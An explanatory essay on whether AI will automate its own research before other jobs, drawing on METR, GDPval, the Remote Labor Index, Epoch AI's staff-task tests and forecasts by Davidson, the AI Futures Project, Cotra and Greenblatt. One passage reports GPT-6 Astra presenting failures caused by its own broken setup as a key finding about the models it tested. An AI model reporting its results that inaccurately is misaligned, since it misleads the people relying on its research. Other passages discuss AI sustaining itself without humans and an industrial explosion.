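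This uncertainty affects how to judge a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks from her reading of the public report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If well-specified tasks count for half of overall progress, and only they have doubled in speed, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast as before, but there is no agreed way to choose those weights.

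METR's own tests show that models are worse at tasks that call for judgement, but not whether they are improving more slowly at them. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task length by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that horizons in the original study doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the study by adding longer and more open-ended tasks.

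In one of these, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing tests is part of AI research and judging philosophical arguments mostly isn't, but the models did poorly at both, so their weakness seems to be in judgement rather than in subjects far from AI research.

METR saw the same pattern in individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be much better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong results in speeding up the training of a small language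 model. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment of its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also gives no figures for how much each stage of training has sped up.

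Readers therefore can't tell whether the hidden evidence covers work without clear answers. It may be mostly technical measurements of training, which would make the acceleration more certain but wouldn't show how well the models handle law or management. METR found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the redactions that the full argument is stronger than the public one. That is plausible, since METR based its conclusions on both the public and the redacted material. But METR also listed reasons why the true acceleration might be lower, including that the historical rate used for comparison was unusually slow. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, and that judgement concerns well-specified tasks.

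Evidence from inside other companies suggests that benchmarks overstate progress even in AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

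The two kinds of horizon are not directly comparable. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while an employee's request may depend on months of shared context, and staff choose which tasks to hand over. Still, the difference between the horizons is so large that we can infer little from a model's research scores about how much of a researcher's job it can do, and even less about a lawyer's.

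### How GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test paid work

Several organisations have tried to measure more directly how well models do paid work. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. It chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and asked experienced professionals to write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rate its work as good as the expert's or better.

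When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The tasks come from law, nursing and other occupations far from AI research, so these scores are evidence of broad capability. However, each task comes with the relevant files and a clear request, while in actual jobs, working out what to do is often a large part of the work.

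The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects to test whether AI agents can do economically valuable work from beginning to end (Mazeika, 2025). Epoch AI reports that it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. That is an average of 25 hours a project, but a few large projects raise the average. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

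Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and ask whether a client would accept it. The score is

automation rate = projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's / all projects.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these scores for July 2026:

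| Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

Import AI (2026) gives a slightly higher top score of 16.1%. On either figure, the best result rose more than sixfold in nine months, so progress has not been limited to coding. It is harder to say whether progress on such work sped up along with progress on benchmarks. METR compared Anthropic's pace before and after October 2025, but the Remote Labor Index began that month, so it has no earlier rate for comparison.

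In autumn 2025, the best score on GDPval was near 50% and the best on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Much of the gap comes from the kinds of work tested. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing professional documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, where an agent has to judge how something looks or sounds. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore weak evidence about how well models do accountancy or law. A project in that index also fails if any important part of it is unacceptable.

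Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and expect models with higher scores to be more useful. But they say even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can win a client or adapt when the client changes their mind halfway through, as a freelancer has to.

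### A benchmark with research and other professions side by side

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, has a test called GDPx that covers both AI research and other professions. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including recursive self-improvement, software engineering, law, finance, biology and chip design. The firm left out fields such as government and real estate because it wanted to test work valuable enough to justify an expensive model.

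GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%. These totals understate both models' abilities because their safety filters sometimes block questions about biology, hacking or alignment. By default, answers in law and finance get no credit unless they are fully correct. This stricter grading could give a model a lower score in law than in AI research even if it were equally good at both.

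Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering, which counts against the idea that other abilities follow from coding skill. Kan and colleagues also found OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with, and blame long reinforcement learning combined with poor fine-tuning data. This explanation is a guess, but if they are right, heavy training can make models worse in ways that capability tests miss. Being unpleasant to work with could make even a brilliant model less useful in almost any job.

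### How the newest models did at Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results as they would an employee's work (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

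A model can have a respectable average score and still automate almost nothing. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each with probability 0.65, it meets all ten with probability 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.95 the figure is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example suggests that a task can go from hardly worth delegating to mostly automated after a fairly small improvement. This has already happened with a basic chart-making exercise, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

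The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

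That last error would be hard to excuse in a human researcher, and it happened in AI research, the work that OpenAI most wants to automate. Knowing to ask whether a surprising result comes from a broken setup would be just as useful to an accountant who finds that a company's profits have doubled overnight. If a developer can train this judgement, it might therefore help in both fields.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with the two models at the top of the ECI and four others. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The test is demanding but small, and the work of an AI research organisation is much closer to AI research than nursing or tax accounting is. The result gives no reason to think these models would do better in a hospital.

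The same models have not automated AI research either. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on RSI Bench and reached OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement, yet it did not meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work. The two tests use different scales, but neither result suggests the model could replace a whole employee.

OpenAI's models improved at ordinary computer work while the company pursued automated research. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 28 of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 32. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer for everyday tasks, OpenAI reports that the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6% from Sol to Astra, while the average time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Failures fell by 31% in research debugging and 20% in computer use. Research may have improved slightly faster, but with only 41 bugs the difference could easily be chance.

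### Language models and a simulated robot

Physical work is further from AI research than any office job, and general language models have begun to do some of it, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

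With 100 attempts, chance alone could move that result by about ten points either way. A simulator also leaves out much of what makes real robots difficult to control, such as worn parts and slippery objects. Even so, 61 successes are impressive for a model that OpenAI sells mainly for professional work on a computer. This is close to the unusual test that Epoch AI wanted. If OpenAI never trained Astra to control robots, the result is good evidence that broad skills can carry over to a very different job. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training data to rule out direct practice as the explanation.

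### What employers have adopted

Employment figures don't directly measure what a model can do. A company may take years to adopt a system that already works, because it has to change its procedures, protect its data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. It may also adopt a system that can't do a whole job. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population in three years, faster than personal computers or the internet spread. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts towards such a figure, so it is a poor measure of automation at work.

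Layoffs are more relevant. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) also describes stalled hiring.

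Layoffs and total employment are weak indicators of what models can do. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better to investors than falling sales. Another may stop hiring junior staff, which isn't counted as a layoff. Total employment can also hold up while AI displaces people, because building data centres creates work. Goldman estimates that related construction employment is 319,000 above its trend.

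Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The best models failed Epoch AI's design task and most projects in the Remote Labor Index, but employers could hire fewer designers even if AI can't fully replace one. If AI does the routine half of the work and a designer fixes the rest, one person may be able to do what used to take two.

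## Forecasts of the gap between automated AI research and automated work in general

Forecasters who give one date for automated AI research and a later date for AI that can do nearly every job are also estimating how long an automated researcher would need to develop whatever general capabilities it lacked. Several people have published such pairs of dates, usually two to four years apart. However, they define the milestones differently, and the wait they expect can be much shorter than the gap between their dates. In the formal models, the gap also tends to be an assumption rather than a result derived from evidence about law, teaching or accounting.

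### Davidson's span from 20% to 100%

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms counts the same as doubling the computing power.

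Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how Davidson began to estimate the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of jobs and one that can do them all. An earlier study had estimated that training a human-level AI would take about 10³⁵ operations, and training a model like GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁴. The compute needed for an AI that could do 20% of jobs had to be between the two, so the gap was less than 12 factors of ten. GPT-4 seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, so Davidson subtracted three factors, leaving nine, and then looked for reasons to narrow the range further.

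This gap runs from partial to full automation, so it doesn't tell us how far other work lags behind research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast that builds on Davidson's, describes his 20% and 100% as shares of the tasks in AI software and hardware research, while Astral Codex Ten describes them as shares of all jobs. Davidson's model covers both kinds of work, and it has a separate setting for how much more training ordinary work requires than research does. The delay then follows from

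delay in years = log(extra training required) / log(yearly growth in effective compute).

If ordinary work needed three times as much effective compute as AI research and the supply grew tenfold a year (both figures are invented), the delay would be log 3 / log 10, or 0.48 years. If the supply grew threefold a year, the delay would be one year. The model can therefore represent a gap between research and other work, but the user has to supply its size.

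With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to do everything in 2040. The AI Futures Project says that newer data on computing power and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model well the period after AI fully automates its own research, when an automated researcher would be acquiring other skills.

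### From superhuman researcher to top expert

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives the two milestones separate names. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI software research. At an AI company today, a SAR would have to choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff whose members all matched the company's best researcher, using at most 1% of the company's computing power. It would also have to do all the company's coding, using at most 5%.

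A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists at virtually all cognitive tasks. Formally, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company. It only needs to be able to do any tenth of these jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing power.

Because the test allows three months, an AI that knew little about tax law in January could still pass if it could gather the records, build the training tasks and learn the subject by the end of March. The test therefore counts breadth that a system could quickly acquire. It leaves out nursing, plumbing and anything else that people can't do from home.

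One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all" is useless without a definition, since the last few per cent of tasks may be much harder than the rest. The 95% figure resolves part of the objection, but a model could meet it while failing at the 5% of remote jobs that depend most on trust or long experience, and those jobs might matter most in a dispute about generality.

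The AI Futures Model follows only two skills closely, coding and research taste. To get a date for TED-AI, it asks how far research taste has to rise beyond the SAR level. The unit is the distance between a median researcher at an AI company and a top one, which the model sets at 3.1 standard deviations. Suppose that TED-AI lies *J* of these steps beyond SAR, and that an AI's research taste rises by *s* standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Then

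factors of ten required = 3.1 × *J* / *s*.

If *J* were 1 and *s* were 2, both invented values, an SAR's developer would need about 35 times as much effective compute (1.55 factors of ten). If *J* were 2, it would need about 1,260 times as much. A small change in *J* can therefore add years to the forecast, and nobody has measured *J*, which has to cover every difference between being an excellent AI researcher and being an excellent lawyer, accountant and teacher. The AI Futures Project warns that translating research ability into general ability this way is "very rough".

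In the calculation, legal skill also improves whenever research taste does, whatever the developer trains the AI on. Someone who thinks narrow training would leave an AI weak at law can set *J* higher, but the calculation gives no basis for choosing how much higher. It is more useful for estimating when AI research will be automated than for determining whether that research would quickly lead to an AI that can do other jobs.

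### The AI Futures Project's latest dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work on the model, adjust its results to reflect their own judgement. Most of their forecasts start with the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's had been January 2035, so the update put it around mid-2033, three years after his median for the automated coder.

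In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. A third forecaster joined the other two and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. For all its dates, the team assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. In a July interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

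In the spring Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project's blog why his dates differ from Kokotajlo's. Within the model, their dates for the automated coder differ mainly because they disagree about the time horizon it needs at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo put this at one year of human work and Lifland at 125 years, a difference that by itself moves the date by 14 months. After the automated coder, they disagree most about how quickly AI's research taste will improve. Kokotajlo set this rate at 3.0, while Lifland set it at 2.1 and has since raised it to 2.3. Lifland calculated that if Kokotajlo used 2.1, his forecast for the time from automated coder to superintelligence would grow from 1 year to 1.75 years. So even their disagreement about the later, general milestones comes mainly from different views about research. These figures would not reflect a dispute between Reed and Greenblatt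 over how long it takes to learn a job.

The model accounts for data shortages only indirectly. It assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland moves his forecast for the automated coder slightly later in case it doesn't. But code is the subject with the most data. If Reed is right that companies mainly lack records of other occupations, most of the delay from data shortages would come after the automated coder, between SAR and TED-AI.

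The August update made very fast transitions less likely because a company now has to train another model before it benefits from a better training method, whereas the earlier version applied the benefit immediately. The third forecaster also allowed a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would stretch the time from automated coder to TED-AI to at least six months. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* makes the related argument that limits on working in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research. The AI Futures Model includes such limits for coding, where a hundred times as many workers make the work only about ten times faster.

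### Cotra's milestones for research and production

Ajeya Cotra divides the work differently. She separates AI research from what she calls AI production, which covers chips, the factories and machines that make them, power plants and everything else that goes into building and running AI. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones for each:

- **Adequacy:** if all the people left, the AI systems could still make some progress, however slowly.
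- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** progress would speed up if the people left.

Farm machinery is enormously valuable but not adequate in this sense, because nothing would get planted without people. Chess programs have reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a good one down. Cotra thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy. She expects parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

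She expects AI production to follow because automated research would produce AI that needs far less data to learn new skills, such as controlling robots, mining ore and making semiconductors. She thinks the remaining work would mainly be installing the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Forethought also relies on automated research leading to much better learning. If it did not, the gap she forecasts would be longer.

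Ryan Greenblatt quotes Cotra's median forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. AI production is a demanding test of breadth in science and physical work, but a much weaker test of whether AI can comfort a patient or persuade a jury. Cotra thinks supremacy in production would mean that AI could beat people at practically any physical goal whose result an outsider could check.

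In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a more extreme version, in which AI could keep itself going and grow if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They discuss tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down, and the weaknesses of today's humanoid robots. Both could delay a chip factory long after AI had mastered research on a computer.

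### Greenblatt's dates and where they come from

Greenblatt gave the most quoted forecast of the gap on the Dwarkesh Podcast in summer 2026. He expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and to be better than people at every job around 2033. These dates imply a gap of about two to three years, which seems to conflict with his statement that once he saw AI fully automating its own research, he would expect the second milestone probably within a year.

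His post for Redwood Research, written that spring, has an earlier set of dates and an explanation. In it he uses parity, in a slightly different sense from Cotra's: a field reaches parity when it would be better off firing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020. Here are the dates side by side:

| Forecast | Milestone in AI research | Broader milestone | Distance between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
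| Cotra | Parity, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity, early 2031 | Parity in AI production and in winning wars, late 2034 | About 3.5 years |
| Greenblatt, summer 2026 | Full automation, 2030 or 2031 | Better than people at every job, around 2033 | 2 to 3 years |

The spring post also covers TED-AI, which Greenblatt takes to include beating the top human experts at remote work in any important research field. His median dates for parity in AI research and for TED-AI were again about 3.5 years apart. But assuming parity comes before 2035, his median estimate of the wait between the two was only about 1.75 years.

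### Why medians can mislead

To see how both figures can be right, imagine five possible futures that a forecaster considers equally likely:

| Future | AI automates research in | Years until it automates other work | AI automates other work in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 | 2029 |
| B | 2029 | 6 | 2035 |
| C | 2031 | 3 | 2034 |
| D | 2035 | 1 | 2036 |
| E | 2045 | 1 | 2046 |

The median date for research is 2031. The dates for other work are 2029, 2034, 2035, 2036 and 2046, so their median is 2035, four years later. But the individual gaps are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 6 years, so the median gap is one year.

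This happens because the two medians come from different futures. The median date for research, 2031, comes from future C, and the median date for other work, 2035, comes from future B. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of four years, which doesn't occur in any of the five futures. Averages don't have this problem. The average dates are 2033.6 and 2036.0, and the difference between them, 2.4 years, equals the average gap.

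Greenblatt gives two reasons why this matters for his forecast. First, each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up and push the later median further out than the typical wait would. Second, he thinks that if AI automates research early, other work will follow more quickly. The five futures above lack this second effect, since two of the early dates have the longest gaps, so the medians can mislead even without it.

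The median gap can be short even when there is a serious chance of a long one. Across the five futures the median is one year, but in two of them other work is automated three or more years after AI research. Someone who planned around the median alone would be poorly prepared for those two.

The forecast wait also shortened between the spring and the summer, from a median of 1.75 years to probably less than one. Part of the change may come from a different starting point. The spring forecast started from parity, an easier milestone than full automation, so its 1.75 years include the time between the two. Greenblatt seems to expect that time to be short, since in the spring he gave a 30% chance of parity and about a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. However, the summer forecast ended with an AI that could beat people at every job, including politics, which sounds harder than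 TED-AI, the end point in the spring. He may simply have come to expect faster progress. He had warned in the spring that his numbers were unstable and had moved within the previous week.

Greenblatt expects a short gap because he thinks automated researchers could produce four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year. Five years of progress is roughly the jump from GPT-3 to Mythos, which took a little over 1,000 times as much computing power to train. Automated researchers would have to make a similar jump mostly through better methods. Greenblatt estimates that using today's methods with GPT-3's computing power would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, so he reckons that five years of AI progress without the extra computing power would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

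Suppose that moving from automated research to every other job requires three years of progress at the ordinary pace. At 4.5 times that pace, it takes 3/4.5, or two-thirds of a year, which fits Greenblatt's forecast. But if one of those three years consists of waiting for real customers, lawsuits or factory runs, and AI can't shorten it, the total is

2/4.5 + 1 = 1.44 years.

If all three years consist of such waiting, faster research wouldn't shorten them. Greenblatt wrote in his spring post that taste and judgement don't yet carry over well between fields and improve more slowly than other agentic skills, which is one reason to expect a longer gap.

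The second milestone is also reached only when AI can do the last job, so many other jobs could become automatable during the gap or before it. For example, Greenblatt expects AI to be able to do the work of Patel's video editors at about the time it fully automates AI research, though the exact date depends on how much developers work on understanding video.

### What 25 researchers expected

Interviews with people in the field give a less precise but wider view. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and most of the others were academics. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then at parts of machine-learning research, and then does whole research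 projects by itself, but their predictions diverged after that point.

The interviewers did not ask for a date by which AI could do every other job, so the study can't be used to estimate the length of the gap. The answers do suggest that a company might hold back an automated researcher even if the system could do other work. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI with advanced coding or research skills to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. Twenty gave a clear answer to the narrower question of whether companies would release models that meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the circumstances.

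Their main reasons were that a public model would help competitors and that computing power is scarce. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If the same computing power could replace only $300,000 of legal work, a company would have a strong reason to spend it on research, even if its model could do legal work well.

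However, financial pressure to release such models came up in ten of the interviews, since AI companies need revenue to raise more money. One researcher at a leading company also expected AI companies to trade with the rest of the economy because they have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". On that view, law firms and hospitals would do much of the work of applying AI to their fields, so how long the gap lasts would depend partly on their willingness to cooperate.

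These views are a year old, and the sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who participated came through personal contacts or recommendations. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group's surroundings may have influenced its views. Company staff, for example, see unreleased models but also work for firms that profit from optimism.

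### What the order would mean for workers

If broad automation comes first, as Erdil and Barnett expect, AI would affect office workers while AI researchers still had jobs. People would still be doing much of the research, so AI would probably improve more slowly than in the other cases. A payroll clerk who lost a job might have several years in another one before AI could do that too. Unemployment would also rise in ordinary occupations before AI research sped up dramatically, which would give governments more time to respond.

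Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last", but he thinks they are doing the reverse. He is mainly concerned about power, because a company that automates its own research first may build systems far beyond anything the public has or knows about. However, clerks would lose their jobs sooner under the order he prefers.

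If AI research and other work become automatable at about the same time, retraining offers little protection. Suppose an accountant starts a two-year course in another profession on the day AI fully automates AI research. If the gap is one year, AI will be able to do the new job before the course ends. The accountant would finish in time in only two of the five futures above.

Adoption would still take time. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* separates improving models from the later stages of building useful products, early adoption, and changing how organisations work. Software engineers, for instance, first tried letting AI write code with little supervision, and only later worked out more reliable ways to use agents. An AI that could do every job could help with all these stages, so they might go faster than for earlier technologies. But a hospital would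 still want trials, and many professions would require a licensed person to sign the documents.

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, even though the US and China agree to slow AI development and AI stops at the TED-AI level in the mid-2030s. A citizens' dividend supports the rest. Without it, the same automation could leave people with no wages and no share of what the machines produce. The scenario is a proposal, not a forecast, and the AI Futures Project gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

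A longer delay would affect AI researchers and programmers first. The loss of employment or human relevance came up in six of Field and colleagues' interviews, and one professor said that companies using recursive self-improvement would not need so many researchers. Lawyers, teachers and accountants would have more time before AI could do their jobs. Some might earn more for a while, because an AI company short of data would have to pay them to record their work and judge the AI's attempts, though this would also help train the AI to replace them.

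But workers can use the extra time only if they know they have it. If companies keep their best research models internal, a law firm could see only gradual improvement in the models available to it, right up to the release of a much more capable system. The absence of layoffs in law would then be weak evidence of how soon they might come. A public record of how much AI research the companies have automated would be a better warning than employment figures from other professions.

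### If AI excelled only at research and engineering

Patel asked Greenblatt what would happen if the skills never carried over to courtrooms, boardrooms and politics. Greenblatt answered that very strong research and development would be enough to transform the world. He included designing chips, building chip factories, running other factories, designing and operating robots, and adapting AI to new fields with whatever data is available. AI with these skills could build more chips and robots, which could then build still more, a process he calls an industrial explosion.

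Patel compared it to arriving in the 18th century able to build steamships, telegraphs and machine guns. Such a visitor could change the world without being good at persuading Parliament, which supports Greenblatt's point that political skill is not the only source of power. But the comparison leaves out how much practical help the visitor would need. Someone would have to supply the iron, land and labour, and Parliament could refuse permission or seize the ships. An AI that already controlled enough robots and factories could do without most of this help, but it would probably need people's cooperation to get that far.

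This case also involves much broader skills than AI research alone, so Greenblatt has to assume, as in his TSMC example, that a good deal of skill carries over to physical engineering. His argument shows that AI could have enormous effects without political and social skills, but not that AI software research would have those effects by itself, unless it leads to skill in other kinds of engineering.

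Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* contrasts automated research that leads quickly to general-purpose agents with a plateau that leads to narrower systems for particular uses. This contrast leaves out Greenblatt's case, in which automated research succeeds but the AI remains weak at many human jobs.

As a result, engineers, laboratory scientists and factory workers could lose their jobs before trial lawyers, salespeople and politicians, contrary to the usual picture of office automation. Jobs that depend on persuasion or personal trust might pay better, because cheap goods would leave people with more money for services that AI couldn't provide. Many ordinary office jobs would probably disappear sooner, since a system that can organise factories and long research projects could also handle much of the scheduling, accounting and purchasing around them.
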